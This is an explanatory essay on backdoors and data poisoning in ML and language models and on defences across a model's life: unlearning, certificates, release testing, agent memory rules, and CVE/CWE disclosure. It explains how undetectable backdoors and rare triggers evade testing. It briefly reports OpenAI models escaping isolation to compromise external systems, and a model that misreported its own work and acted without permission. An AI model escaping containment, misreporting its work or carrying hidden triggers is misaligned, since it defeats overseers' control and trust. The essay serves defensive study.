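Some backdoors are provably out of reach of any practical test. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues gave the first such proofs in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check. The backdoored model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature:

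output = the attacker's choice if the signature is valid, the normal answer otherwise

A tester who can only send inputs and look at the outputs would have to forge a digital signature to see any difference. The proof assumes that no efficient program can forge one, and the security of software updates and bank transfers depends on the same assumption.

Someone who can read the model's weights and code would notice a signature check, so Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues gave a different construction for that case. Some training methods start by choosing features at random. The attacker uses the prescribed method and data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Telling these numbers from properly drawn ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The construction applies only to networks with one hidden layer. In one variant,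 an outsider without the secret can do at least as much damage as the attacker, as Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*.

Their own backdoor works in deeper networks, and even a tester with unlimited computing power could not detect it. The attacker knows a secret vector z, which can be added to any input to make a very different input that produces almost the same output. An honestly trained network of this kind also contains such vectors, but nobody can find them in a reasonable time. A tester with unlimited computing power could find one but would not know whether anybody had planted it. The proof requires a first layer of fixed random numbers that compresses the input, and later layers that keep small changes small and large changes large.

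*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the idea to already trained image classifiers, though the backdoors are hidden only from efficient tests. There is also a version for language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical, partly because even a model without a backdoor would have to contain deliberately scrambled programs.

In all of these proofs the attacker constructs the weights or chooses the randomness, which someone who only uploads documents or rates answers can't do. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), as Khilar summarises it, argues that poisoning works only if the model can learn from examples to recognise the trigger. A trigger check as complicated as a digital signature is too hard to learn, so nobody could install it by poisoning. If the check is easy enough to learn, a defender with the weights can in principle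 reconstruct it. This is encouraging because in most attacks on systems in use, the attacker supplies only material to learn from. But the argument doesn't provide a working detector, and Khilar's own method failed against an attacker who had prepared for it.

### Ways to remove a flaw

Finding the trace of a backdoor may not be enough to remove the backdoor. Khilar restored the original value of every weight that the method uses to reveal the trigger, but the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Other weights evidently helped make it work too.

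A company that suspects a flaw has four main options:

| Method | Cost | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from clean data | The full cost of training | Bad examples that nobody identified, and triggers that models learn from clean data |
| Rollback | Little computing, but the loss of everything learned since | Anything planted before the checkpoint |
| Targeted unlearning | Some further fine-tuning | A weaker backdoor, or internal traces of it |
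| Deleting memories | Very little | Copies in summaries, actions already taken, and weights trained on the same conversations |

Retraining is the most thorough option, but it often takes too long. Li and colleagues quote figures showing that AlexNet, an early image classifier, took about an hour to fine-tune and more than six days to train from scratch. Retraining a language model that took months to train is not feasible after every suspicious upload. Retraining also requires knowing which examples or sources to exclude, whereas rollback requires only a rough date.

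Targeted unlearning is fine-tuning that teaches a model to stop a particular behaviour. If the defender knows a backdoor's trigger, this is fairly simple, because they can train the model on many inputs that contain the trigger, paired with normal answers. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for defenders who don't know the trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor will disappear too.

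In 115 experiments with an agent based on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, planting a second backdoor as a defense erased the original in about 56% of cases. In most of the others, the original trigger still worked to some extent or now set off the defender's backdoor. The researchers then taught the model to ignore the second trigger and do the user's task, and the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they instead taught it to point out the trigger and refuse, the rate fell that low in 14 of 18 runs.

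If the attacker had planted two, three or four backdoors together, the defender's new backdoor erased only about 36% of them. Even when a defender knew one of the triggers and removed it directly, 8 of the 60 others remained. Traces of the original trigger also remained in the model's internal activity after its behaviour had returned to normal. It isn't clear whether later training could turn such a trace back into a working backdoor, but this is worth checking because hidden backdoors in image models have returned after fine-tuning. The attackers in these experiments also hadn't hardened their backdoors against removal, unlike the attackers in Zhan and colleagues' work.

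In special cases, a defender can neutralise a backdoor without finding it or changing the model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. They begin with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y safely, the user picks a random number u and has the program calculate

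(x + u) + (y − u)

The random number cancels out, so the result should still be x + y, but the program never receives the original pair. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

Tampering with the answer for one particular x and y gains an attacker nothing, because the program receives only scrambled inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend this to models whose correct answers approximately follow a linear rule, a polynomial or certain other simple functions. The defence works even against undetectable backdoors, since it assumes only that the model has good average accuracy. But the correct answers must have enough structure for the defender to reconstruct one from others, and nobody knows how to write a chatbot request as the sum of two random requests.

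### What a certified guarantee promises

Most defences have been shown to work only against the attacks that somebody tried. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a result or do more than a stated amount of damage.

Suppose a company divides its training mail into 101 piles, using a fixed rule that depends only on each message's content. It trains one spam filter on each pile and lets the filters vote. If 80 filters classify a new message as spam and 21 don't, an attacker would have to change 30 votes to reverse the result. Each message the attacker adds goes into one pile and can influence only one filter, so adding up to 29 messages can't reverse the result, whatever they contain.

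However, each filter learns from only about 1% of the mail, so it will probably be less accurate. The guarantee also ends at the 30th message, and the original decision may have been wrong anyway. To withstand 250 poisoned documents this way, a company would need at least 501 separately trained models, nearly all of them in agreement. Training that many large language models would be impractical, though it is conceivable for spam filters.

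Certificates like this assume that the attacker adds all of the material before training starts. A system that learns in use gives the attacker a chance to watch and adapt. Bose and Lessard (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, developed certificates for that situation. ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning* explains them using a system that learns a single number, the average of the data it receives. A simple rule of this kind is

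new estimate = old estimate + η·(new value − old estimate)

Suppose the true average is 0, values can range from −10 to 10, and the attacker supplies 5% of them. If the attacker always sends 10, the estimate moves towards 0.5. An attacker who can see the current estimate can do more damage by pushing it further in whichever direction it is already wrong. The certificate caps the expected damage from every such strategy, including ones nobody has thought of.

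The researchers also use the certificate to design the learner, choosing settings that balance accuracy when there is no attacker against the worst damage an attacker could do. In tests on 50 bell-shaped distributions, ten of which were used to choose the settings, the resulting learner estimated the average under attack much better than one with no defence. ServiceNow suggests that the same approach could protect the reward models that companies train on people's ratings, but that task is very different from estimating an average.

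Even a perfect certificate of this kind would hold only up to the assumed share of poisoned data. If the company assumes 5% and the attacker supplies 10%, the guarantee no longer applies. A factory that retrains a detector on readings from its own sensors may be able to justify its assumed share, but a chatbot company that accepts ratings from free accounts would first have to know how many of those accounts belong to the same person.

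## What would security over a system's whole life look like?

No method yet reliably finds or removes learned flaws, so a company that keeps training a released system needs protection at every stage, from the click that produces a training example to the retirement of the last copy of an old version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, calls this "defense in depth across the model lifecycle". Defence in depth, an old idea in security, means giving a system several protections so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others.

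One update to a coding assistant can illustrate the steps in securing a system over its whole life. The assistant in this example, like Cursor's Composer, learns from its users' reactions and gets a new checkpoint every five hours. Jackson and colleagues describe how Cursor tests and monitors Composer, but not how it limits contributors or protects its checkpoints. The best guidance on the other steps comes from spam filtering, medical software and the largest AI companies.

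### Limiting what one account can teach

The update starts with a batch of users' reactions, and an attacker with ordinary accounts may have supplied some of them, for example to make the model write insecure code more often. Google had the same problem when spammers reported their own mail as legitimate. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, recommends preventing a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large fraction of the training data. A company can limit the number of examples it takes from each user, or give less weight to each further example. If a user's second example counts for a half, the third for a third and so on, 100 examples count as much as about five full ones.

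Limiting the fraction may not be enough. One per cent of a million examples is 10,000, while Hillel and colleagues needed no more than about 200 ratings to teach a small model false statements. The number of bad examples often matters more than their share, so it is safer to limit the number each account can contribute. The company also has to count across updates, because an account allowed five examples per update could contribute 720 in a month of 144 updates. If the limit were five per month instead, an attacker who needs 200 examples would need 40 accounts.

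Forty accounts aren't hard to get. Bursztein writes that such limits are a major reason for the very active black market in accounts and internet addresses. The company could make suitable accounts more expensive to get by learning only from paying accounts that are several months old, but the assistant would then learn nothing from new users or people who can't afford a subscription.

Bursztein also advises against letting feedback lead directly to a penalty. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking. Similarly, a software firm's staff could reject a coding assistant's suggestions whenever they use a rival's product. Before training the assistant to avoid such suggestions, the company that trains it should look for other evidence that they were bad, such as code that fails its tests. This advice comes from long experience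 with Gmail, but Bursztein gives no figures for how much each measure helped.

### Provenance and screening

Each example the company accepts should have a provenance record with the account, the time and the checkpoint that produced the suggestion. Red Hat, a business software company, also recommends keeping an unalterable snapshot of each training set so engineers can repeat the training later.

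Provenance records make poisoning much easier to repair, though they don't prevent it. Suppose the company discovers a hostile account after update 100, and the records show that its examples went into updates 61 and 64. Engineers can then return to checkpoint 60 and retrain without those examples. Without records, they would have to guess how far back to go.

A screening program then searches the batch for passwords, personal data, duplicates and suspicious patterns. It will remove careless and crude material, but *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that harmful training data can pass safety screening. A batch that seems harmless alone can also produce a backdoor once the company adds clean data, as the experiments with German-speaking models showed. It is therefore more useful to test a model trained on the actual mixture.

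The company also needs to know the history of its starting model. Careful records of user reactions don't help if the assistant was built from a checkpoint that someone else had already poisoned. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) likens finding a backdoor in a model's weights to finding a needle in a haystack, so it makes sense to choose a supplier carefully rather than rely on inspecting the model afterwards.

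### Isolated training

Training should happen on machines cut off from the internet and the rest of the developer's network. This makes it harder for an intruder to alter the weights, or for a website to influence a model that practises by using tools. It also helps contain a model that misuses those tools. But according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, some of the company's models got past their isolation during security tests and compromised systems at Hugging Face.

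OpenAI tightened its rules afterwards. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network controls designed so that breaking into one job doesn't by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something. On-call staff are expected to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

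The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) states that by November, OpenAI was training models without an internet connection, and work stopped automatically if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet. OpenAI could also halt a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order.

These measures suit a laboratory where the model practises on the company's own machines. Composer's training examples come from programmers' computers, which Cursor can't isolate. Cursor can isolate the program that turns those examples into new weights, but that won't stop a dishonest rating that arrives in the usual way.

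### How small losses add up

The new checkpoint now needs testing. Suppose the company accepts any update that is at most 0.5% worse than the last one at refusing harmful requests. That sounds strict, but one update every five hours makes 144 in a 30-day month. If each loses the full amount, the share of the original refusals that remains is

0.995^144 ≈ 0.49

An assistant that refused 95% of harmful requests at the start of the month would refuse about 46% at the end. The individual tests might show nothing unusual, because with 1,000 test requests, chance alone can easily shift the measured difference between two versions by a percentage point, twice the permitted loss. Updates are unlikely to lose the maximum every time, but a persistent attacker or a badly designed reward could push them all in the same direction. Composer's reward did this by steadily encouraging clarifying questions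 over edits.

The company should therefore also compare every version with a fixed baseline, such as the version that passed its most thorough safety review. If it allows a total loss of 2% from the baseline, the fifth update in the example fails, because 0.995^5 is about 0.975. The company would then find the problem after about a day instead of a month, if its test is large enough to measure a 2% loss.

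Medical statisticians call this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients that the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it correctly clears. In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 percentage points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse switched with each update. Each version could pass as an acceptable trade-off when compared with the one before it, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

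When the simulated regulator compared each proposal only with the latest approved version, both measures ended significantly below their starting levels. Comparing each proposal with all previously approved versions limited the decline.

Comparing updates with only the first version had a different weakness. In another simulation, where the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better, this policy had the worst results of those compared and behaved much like approving everything. For example, if a coding assistant's refusal rate has risen from 90% to 97%, a bad update that cuts it to 91% still beats the original. Comparing with the latest approved version worked best in that simulation. A company should compare updates with both versions, or use the stricter rule of comparing with every approved version.

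Frequent testing creates another problem because mistaken approvals add up. If a test wrongly passes a bad update 5% of the time, a company that tests 144 bad updates in a month will release about seven of them. Feng and colleagues' stricter policies limit the expected number of bad approvals over a period and divide this allowance among the tests, which makes each test harder to pass. In the simulations, this controlled the decline without blocking many good updates.

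The simulated patients stayed much the same over time, though. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses the harder case in which conditions change and the earlier guarantees no longer hold. Coding assistants fall under this case because programmers constantly adopt new languages and tools. Comparisons of average performance also won't expose a backdoor that affects only inputs with a trigger.

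### Why random tests miss rare triggers

Suppose a fault affects a share p of inputs, and the company tests n inputs chosen at random. The chance that it misses the fault every time is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of meeting the fault at least once, it needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

This comes to about 300 tests for a fault that affects 1% of inputs, and about 3 million for one that affects one input in a million. If an assistant had a new checkpoint every five hours, running 3 million tests on each would require roughly 170 tests per second, continuously.

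A rich company might be able to pay for that, but 3 million is a best case, based on a trigger that occurs in one test input in a million and a test that recognises the bad answer. Some triggers, like the spam filter's invisible character, never occur in normal inputs. A trigger of five words chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 3 × 10^23 possibilities. Random tests are good at finding common faults, but they are practically useless against a trigger that someone chose because it was rare.

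Scanners that search for triggers can help, though attackers who know how a scanner works have defeated some of them. The company should also assume that some triggers will get through, and restrict what the assistant may do. *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* recommends running coding assistants with as few privileges as possible in a restrictive sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. An assistant without network access can't send a programmer's passwords to a stranger, whatever it has learned. It can still write insecure code, so somebody has to review the code before it is used.

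### A release check that held

Tests protect users only if a bad result can stop a release. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite some expert testers' misgivings. It later said that its tests for deception and hallucination had mostly been used to track progress and couldn't directly block a launch.

In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed this. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help, so holding it back had a commercial cost.

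*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

This is good evidence that comparing a model with an earlier version can reveal a serious decline, and that a company will sometimes act on it. We can learn little from it about hidden triggers, because these faults showed up in the company's alignment tests. OpenAI also had much more time to consider a major new model than anyone has to consider an update that comes every five hours.

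OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the cancellation, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organised, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A coding company could not write a serious safety case every five hours, but it could write one for the whole process, stating which changes may go out automatically and which need a new review.

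### Signatures and gradual release

After the tests, the company uses a program to reduce the checkpoint's file of weights to a short fingerprint, which it signs with a secret key. Before loading the file, each server recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature. If someone has changed even one weight since the tests, the fingerprints won't match and the server refuses the file. The signed record can also list the parent checkpoint, the training snapshot and the test results.

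Signatures protect against an intruder who swaps or alters a checkpoint between the test and the release, but they don't make a model safe. The attacker in *Kerkoporta* publishes a poisoned checkpoint openly and could sign it validly. A customer who checked the signature would learn only that the file hadn't changed since it was signed. Red Hat advises customers to treat other people's checkpoints like other people's code, by verifying where they came from and keeping to one exact version.

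The company can next test the checkpoint without showing its answers to users. In what Bursztein calls a dark launch, the old and new versions process the same traffic and engineers compare the results. This works well for a spam filter, where it is suspicious if the new version suddenly accepts many more messages. Bursztein also recommends a "golden" data set of normal and hostile examples that every new version must classify correctly.

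A dark launch doesn't show how programmers react, so the checkpoint then goes to a small share of users. If 1% of them get a bad version first, the other 99% are safe as long as somebody notices in time. But popularity in such a trial isn't evidence of safety, as OpenAI found when trial users liked a flattering model. It has since promised an "alpha" phase in which users can choose to try some new versions before launch and comment on them directly. An attacker who has planted a trigger can wait until the trial is over, so gradual release helps mainly with faults that appear in ordinary use.

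### Monitoring, rollback and retirement

After releasing the new version to everyone, the company should monitor things that its reward doesn't measure, such as refusals, security flaws in accepted code and how often the assistant edits anything. Cursor found Composer's habit of avoiding edits through this kind of monitoring. User feedback may soon arrive too late for a five-hour cycle. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer now usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but they expect agents to work on longer tasks and get feedback only every few hours or less often. A company could then replace a checkpoint before anyone had judged its longest pieces of work.

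The company needs a rollback ready in case monitoring finds a fault. OpenAI's rollback of the flattering model took about 24 hours, and a system updated every five hours would produce almost five new checkpoints in that time. The company must therefore also stop training and remove the bad examples from its queue. Otherwise the next update could teach the restored version the same fault.

Bursztein recommends preparing an incident plan in advance, including a way to delay or halt processing and a list of people to call. Storage shouldn't be an obstacle to keeping checkpoints. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, so a month's 144 checkpoints need about 29 terabytes. The software around the model is often the difficult part. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) examined a machine-learning product with millions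 of users and found code that relied on a model's outputs following a particular pattern. Some systems had to keep an old model running beside the new one until the latter had processed enough data. The researchers conclude that this slows security fixes and often lets vulnerabilities persist for a long time.

Retiring a model raises the same problem. A vulnerable checkpoint is dangerous as long as any customer or forgotten service still uses it. The company should withdraw its approval so that servers won't load the file, find the copies that customers have fine-tuned, and keep one copy offline for investigators. It also has to track any of the retired model's answers used to train newer models, because those models can pick up its habits, as happened with OpenAI's goblins.

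### Rules for an agent's memory

An agent's memory can change with every task, so the company can't test each state before the agent uses it. The rules have to apply when the agent saves or retrieves an entry. Five rules might have prevented the loss in the earlier example, where a stranger's email about a supplier's new bank account led to a payment three weeks later:

| Rule | What it would do in the example | What could still go wrong |
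|---|---|---|
| Limit who may write | The assistant reads the email but can't save a stranger's claims | The assistant also forgets useful facts from email, and an intruder may write from a colleague's account |
| Label the source | The entry says that an unknown sender made the claim | The model may ignore the label |
| Set an expiry date | The entry disappears after two weeks, before the payment | The attacker can send another email |
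| Require review | The user has to confirm any entry that changes a payment | Busy users approve without reading |
| Delete thoroughly | Deleting the entry also deletes summaries based on it | The money may already have gone |

Some of these rules depend on each other. If the assistant writes a weekly summary and drops the source labels, the stranger's claim becomes one of the assistant's own notes. A summary should keep the label of its least trusted source and link to every entry it used, so that people can find the copies of a claim that turns out to be false.

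A memory entry's expiry date should depend on who made the statement. If a user says "I'm allergic to nuts", the assistant should remember this until the user changes it, but it can safely forget most claims from strangers after a week or two. Users won't review every entry, because an agent that saves 20 a day accumulates 600 in a month. It makes more sense to ask for confirmation only when an entry is about to affect money, passwords or other people.

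Little direct evidence supports this set of rules. *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* similarly recommends examining rules files, which contain standing instructions for a coding assistant, as carefully as other critical components from outside. Limiting who may write looks more promising than automatic filtering, because the broad filter that Dong and colleagues tried also flagged many honest questions.

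Source labels and deletion also won't help much when the harm comes from the agent's own honest notes, as in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, where no single entry caused it. OpenAI has seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory made flattery worse, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. Addressing this problem would require testing the agent with a well-filled memory as well as an empty one, and perhaps regularly clearing out old strategies.

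### What the controls cost

The most obvious drawback is delay. If the coding company tried out one checkpoint at a time and gave each three days, about as long as OpenAI took to recognise the flattery, it could release ten a month instead of 144. Security fixes would wait in the same queue unless the company had a faster route for them. Restoring an earlier version that has already passed its tests, or temporarily switching off one of the assistant's tools, is less risky than releasing new weights, so both could reasonably skip the trial.

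Close monitoring takes computing power too. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 while it strengthened its defences. In August, its largest planned run was still on hold.

Users would get less personalisation. After the flattery episode, OpenAI wrote that a single default can't capture every preference, which is a good reason to let a system adapt to people. But if Cursor gave 1,000 organisations their own versions of Composer and changed each one every five hours, it would have 144,000 checkpoints a month to test. Limits on contributions also work badly in small groups. In a firm with 50 programmers, each supplies 2% of the examples on average, so limits that made everyone's influence negligible would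 also stop the system from learning from them. Personal preferences stored as editable text, under the memory rules, would be easier to control than personal sets of weights.

The privacy risk is the hardest drawback to reduce. A company that wants to trace a bad update has to know which account supplied which example, and a programmer's examples may contain unreleased code or passwords. The company could store account names separately from the examples and delete the link between them after 90 days, but then it couldn't trace a backdoor discovered after that. Old checkpoints also pose a privacy risk because, as Red Hat warns, models can memorise parts of their training data. If a user asks the company to delete some data and the company later restores a checkpoint from before the request, the model may regain what it learned from that data.

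### Should a released model stay frozen?

A simpler policy is to train the model once, test it thoroughly and leave it unchanged. Strangers can't poison training that has ended, and the safety test results still apply to the model people use. The company also needs no contribution limits, drift tests or five-hourly signatures. US medical regulators traditionally took this approach and approved only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval.

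Freezing a system looks best where the task changes slowly and mistakes have serious consequences. Even for a coding assistant like Composer, the measured benefits of constant learning have been modest, and a company might sensibly decide they aren't worth the extra risk.

However, a frozen model gradually goes out of date. Evtimov and colleagues point out that as the world changes, unfamiliar situations lower the model's performance and can create new openings for attackers. A frozen coding assistant may keep recommending a software package after someone finds a serious security hole in it. A frozen spam filter gives spammers as long as they like to find messages that it accepts. A company that hasn't kept its training and release process working also can't correct such faults quickly.

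Freezing the weights also doesn't remove flaws that the model already has. A backdoor from the original training will stay at full strength, while ordinary updates might have weakened it. And if a company freezes the weights but lets the agent keep a memory, the system can still learn through that memory.

Evtimov and colleagues suggest a compromise that seems better than either extreme. They found it more practical to keep the main model unchanged and surround it with separate defences, which engineers can update quickly when they discover a new attack. For the coding assistant, a separate program could block a newly discovered dangerous package within the hour, while the next version of the model goes through its full tests. Such a program can't protect against a fault that nobody has discovered. Defences that learn from users would also need the same protection as the model. Evtimov and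 colleagues drew largely on experience with image-recognition systems from before 2020.

How often the company should then update the model depends on how much it loses by waiting. Four weekly updates at the same 0.5% allowance would leave at least 98% of the original refusals after a month, compared with 49% after 144 updates. Each weekly update may change the model more because it contains more new material, but the company has time to test it properly. Cursor has a technical reason to update more often, because training on reactions to older versions is harder and more likely to push a behaviour too far. That reason supports frequent training in the laboratory or with a few volunteers more strongly than it supports giving every programmer new weights five times a day.

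## How do disclosure rules, standards and laws treat a system that changes?

Suppose a researcher finds that a company's coding assistant writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in a project. If the cause were a programming mistake, the researcher would normally tell the company privately, the company would write a patch (a correction to the program), and customers would install it. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, a policy brief from CSET, write that these practices developed over 40 years and have often shortened the time between finding a flaw and fixing it. They argue that many of them have to change for machine learning.

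Many publicly known flaws also get a number through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) describe as a voluntary international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Organisations called numbering authorities, many of them software makers, assign the numbers. Customers can look up a numbered flaw to see which versions of a product have it and check whether they use one of those versions. A companion list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), covers general kinds of weakness, such as failing to check who is making a request, rather than flaws in particular products.

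*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, a 2024 paper, argues that both systems were designed for static flaws in code and lack support for flaws that come from data.

### Patches, versions and exploits

Programmers can often fix an ordinary flaw with a small local change, but a learned flaw has no faulty line of code to correct. Lohn and Hoffman expect most repairs to be partial and expensive. In one competition to protect image classifiers against subtle noise, the winning entry trained on over a billion images. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and altered pictures still fooled it more than half of the time. When OpenAI noticed a bug affecting its language model GPT-3, it decided that fixing it wasn't worth the estimated $4.6 million cost of retraining. Protecting against one attack can also make another easier. For example, a defence that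 stops attackers from hiding a tank in a picture may help them make a tank appear where there is none.

The competition concerned evasion, so it doesn't show that poisoning is equally hard to repair. Rollback has drawbacks, but it is much closer to a complete patch than anything the classifier's defenders had.

Security teams normally find vulnerable machines by looking up which version each one runs, and they check a patch against a digital fingerprint that the vendor publishes. Neither method works well if every user's model is slightly different. Lohn and Hoffman give the example of phones that start with the same model but adapt to their owners' faces. A deceptive picture might unlock one phone but none of the others.

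Constant updates make reported flaws harder to check. CSET's workshop report notes that vulnerabilities can be very short-lived when a company keeps retraining on new data. Project Zero, Google's security research team, usually gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A model with a new checkpoint every five hours would go through 432 versions in that time. By then the flaw might have faded away or become stronger, and an outsider with access to only the latest version could not check the original report.

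Because vendors often can't supply a complete fix, Lohn and Hoffman want disclosure to inform users as well, and to emphasise ways of limiting the damage. They criticise the reasoning behind a British government policy of not disclosing flaws in "vulnerable-by-design" software. The policy is based on the view that fixing one flaw in such software brings no security benefit. Applied to machine learning, it could leave many users unaware of the risks they are taking. Lohn and Hoffman's advice suits an organisation that runs its own copy of a model. Someone who uses a hosted chatbot can stop using it or turn off a feature, but only the company can inspect the weights or restore an earlier version.

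Their advice on exploits (working demonstrations of an attack) holds up less well today. They recommend publishing more of them, partly because security teams need them to test customised models and partly because attacks on machine learning are often unreliable in practice. A pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it, for example, fails if a single frame of video reveals the launcher. But in the most heavily poisoned coding agents in *Kerkoporta*, the triggers worked in the great majority of attempts, even on unfamiliar projects. The exploit for such a backdoor is little more than the trigger, so anybody who reads it can use it. Owners of fine-tuned copies still need the trigger to test them, so it would be sensible to give it to known customers first and publish it later.

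### Can a model get a CVE number?

Before chatbots were common, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues used thought experiments in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2020) to explore what would happen if machine-learning flaws got CVE numbers. They thought the numbers could at least help AI researchers and security staff talk to each other, and would introduce the researchers to the practical side of security.

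The programme's rules don't exclude AI. At a workshop in October 2024, the CVE Program (2024) presented its revised rules as technology-neutral, with the comment "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" It has been harder to agree on what should get a CVE number. In January 2025 the CVE Program (2025) recorded that a survey by its AI working group had produced "surprisingly mixed results". By October the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the playbook focused on problems such as prompt injection and on faults in how programs load model files. The group emphasised that most issues arise in the applications that use models rather than in the models.

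NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives the fullest argument for that position. It proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a CVE number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA answers no in almost all cases. If a carefully altered picture can fool any model, giving each model a separate CVE number would not help users. NVIDIA argues that the application should instead control who can query the model and what happens to the answers.

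NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a deliberately poisoned model. The poisoned weights are then a particular file that people can identify and avoid. A record would work well for a checkpoint like the one in *Kerkoporta*, because it could include the file's fingerprint and instructions to go back to the original model. It would work less well for copies that customers had already fine-tuned, because their fingerprints would be different. To be useful, the record would also have to include the parent model's name and instructions for testing models derived from it.

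The emphasis on deliberate poisoning is harder to justify, because models that nobody has attacked can have triggers too. A customer needs much the same information about these triggers as about planted ones, and may be unable to tell them apart. But Tao and colleagues found unplanted triggers in every model they searched, so numbering them all might well produce the noise that NVIDIA fears. A reasonable compromise would be to number any trigger that works reliably in a widely used model and can cause serious harm, whatever its origin.

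OpenAI, which assigns CVE numbers for its own products, uses different criteria. Its November 2025 policy excludes problems with a model's behaviour or content, which OpenAI asks people to report through separate safety channels (OpenAI, 2025). It also generally assigns no number to problems on its own servers. A backdoor that ChatGPT learned from users' ratings would probably be excluded on both grounds.

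Leaving out server problems makes sense because customers have nothing to install if OpenAI repairs ChatGPT for everyone at once. But under this policy, a learned flaw could appear and disappear without being entered in the main public catalogue, which makes it harder to find out how often such flaws occur. Customers might also want to check work that the assistant did while it had the flaw, because a company that accepted code from a poisoned assistant in March still has that code after the assistant is repaired in April.

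Flaws in the applications around models do get CVE numbers. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 32 CVE records that cite prompt injection as a weakness. The latest, dated 25 November 2026, concerns a fault in Kiro Web that involves operating-system commands. Application flaws are easier to describe than flaws in weights because each belongs to a product that somebody can correct. The CVE Program's pilot for what it calls frontier AI researchers requires records to identify a product by its repository or download and to give the most usable information about affected versions, such as a range of releases. A record for a downloaded checkpoint could meet those requirements, but a hosted model that changes several times a day has no download and usually no version number that its customers can see.

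Alhajjar and colleagues recommend clear criteria for cataloguing AI weaknesses and testing methods that account for chance. Vulnerability records would have to account for it too. The backdoors in *Kerkoporta* worked much more often in some coding programs than in others, so a record that listed each program only as "affected" would be accurate but would leave out most of what a customer needs to know.

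Improving records for AI models has to compete with more urgent work. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for a forum on AI that the CVE Program (2026) held in July. Participants discussed the large number of reports from AI systems that search ordinary software for bugs, including duplicates and false alarms that already overburden open-source maintainers.

### Four weaknesses specific to AI

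CWE could in principle cover learned flaws more easily than CVE, because its entries describe kinds of weakness and don't have to name a product or version. In April 2026 its editors at MITRE gathered the entries relevant to AI into one view. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* shows that the view contained 17 of the list's 944 weaknesses. Thirteen of the 17 were general software weaknesses, such as running a program with more privileges than it needs.

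The other four appear in MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* and cover inputs altered to fool a recognition system, failure to check a generative model's output, prompt injection, and badly chosen settings for generating answers. None of them is about poisoned training data, altered weights or false entries in an agent's memory. But the entry on prompt injection, as reproduced in GCVE's *CWE 1427*, recommends testing again whenever a model's weights are updated.

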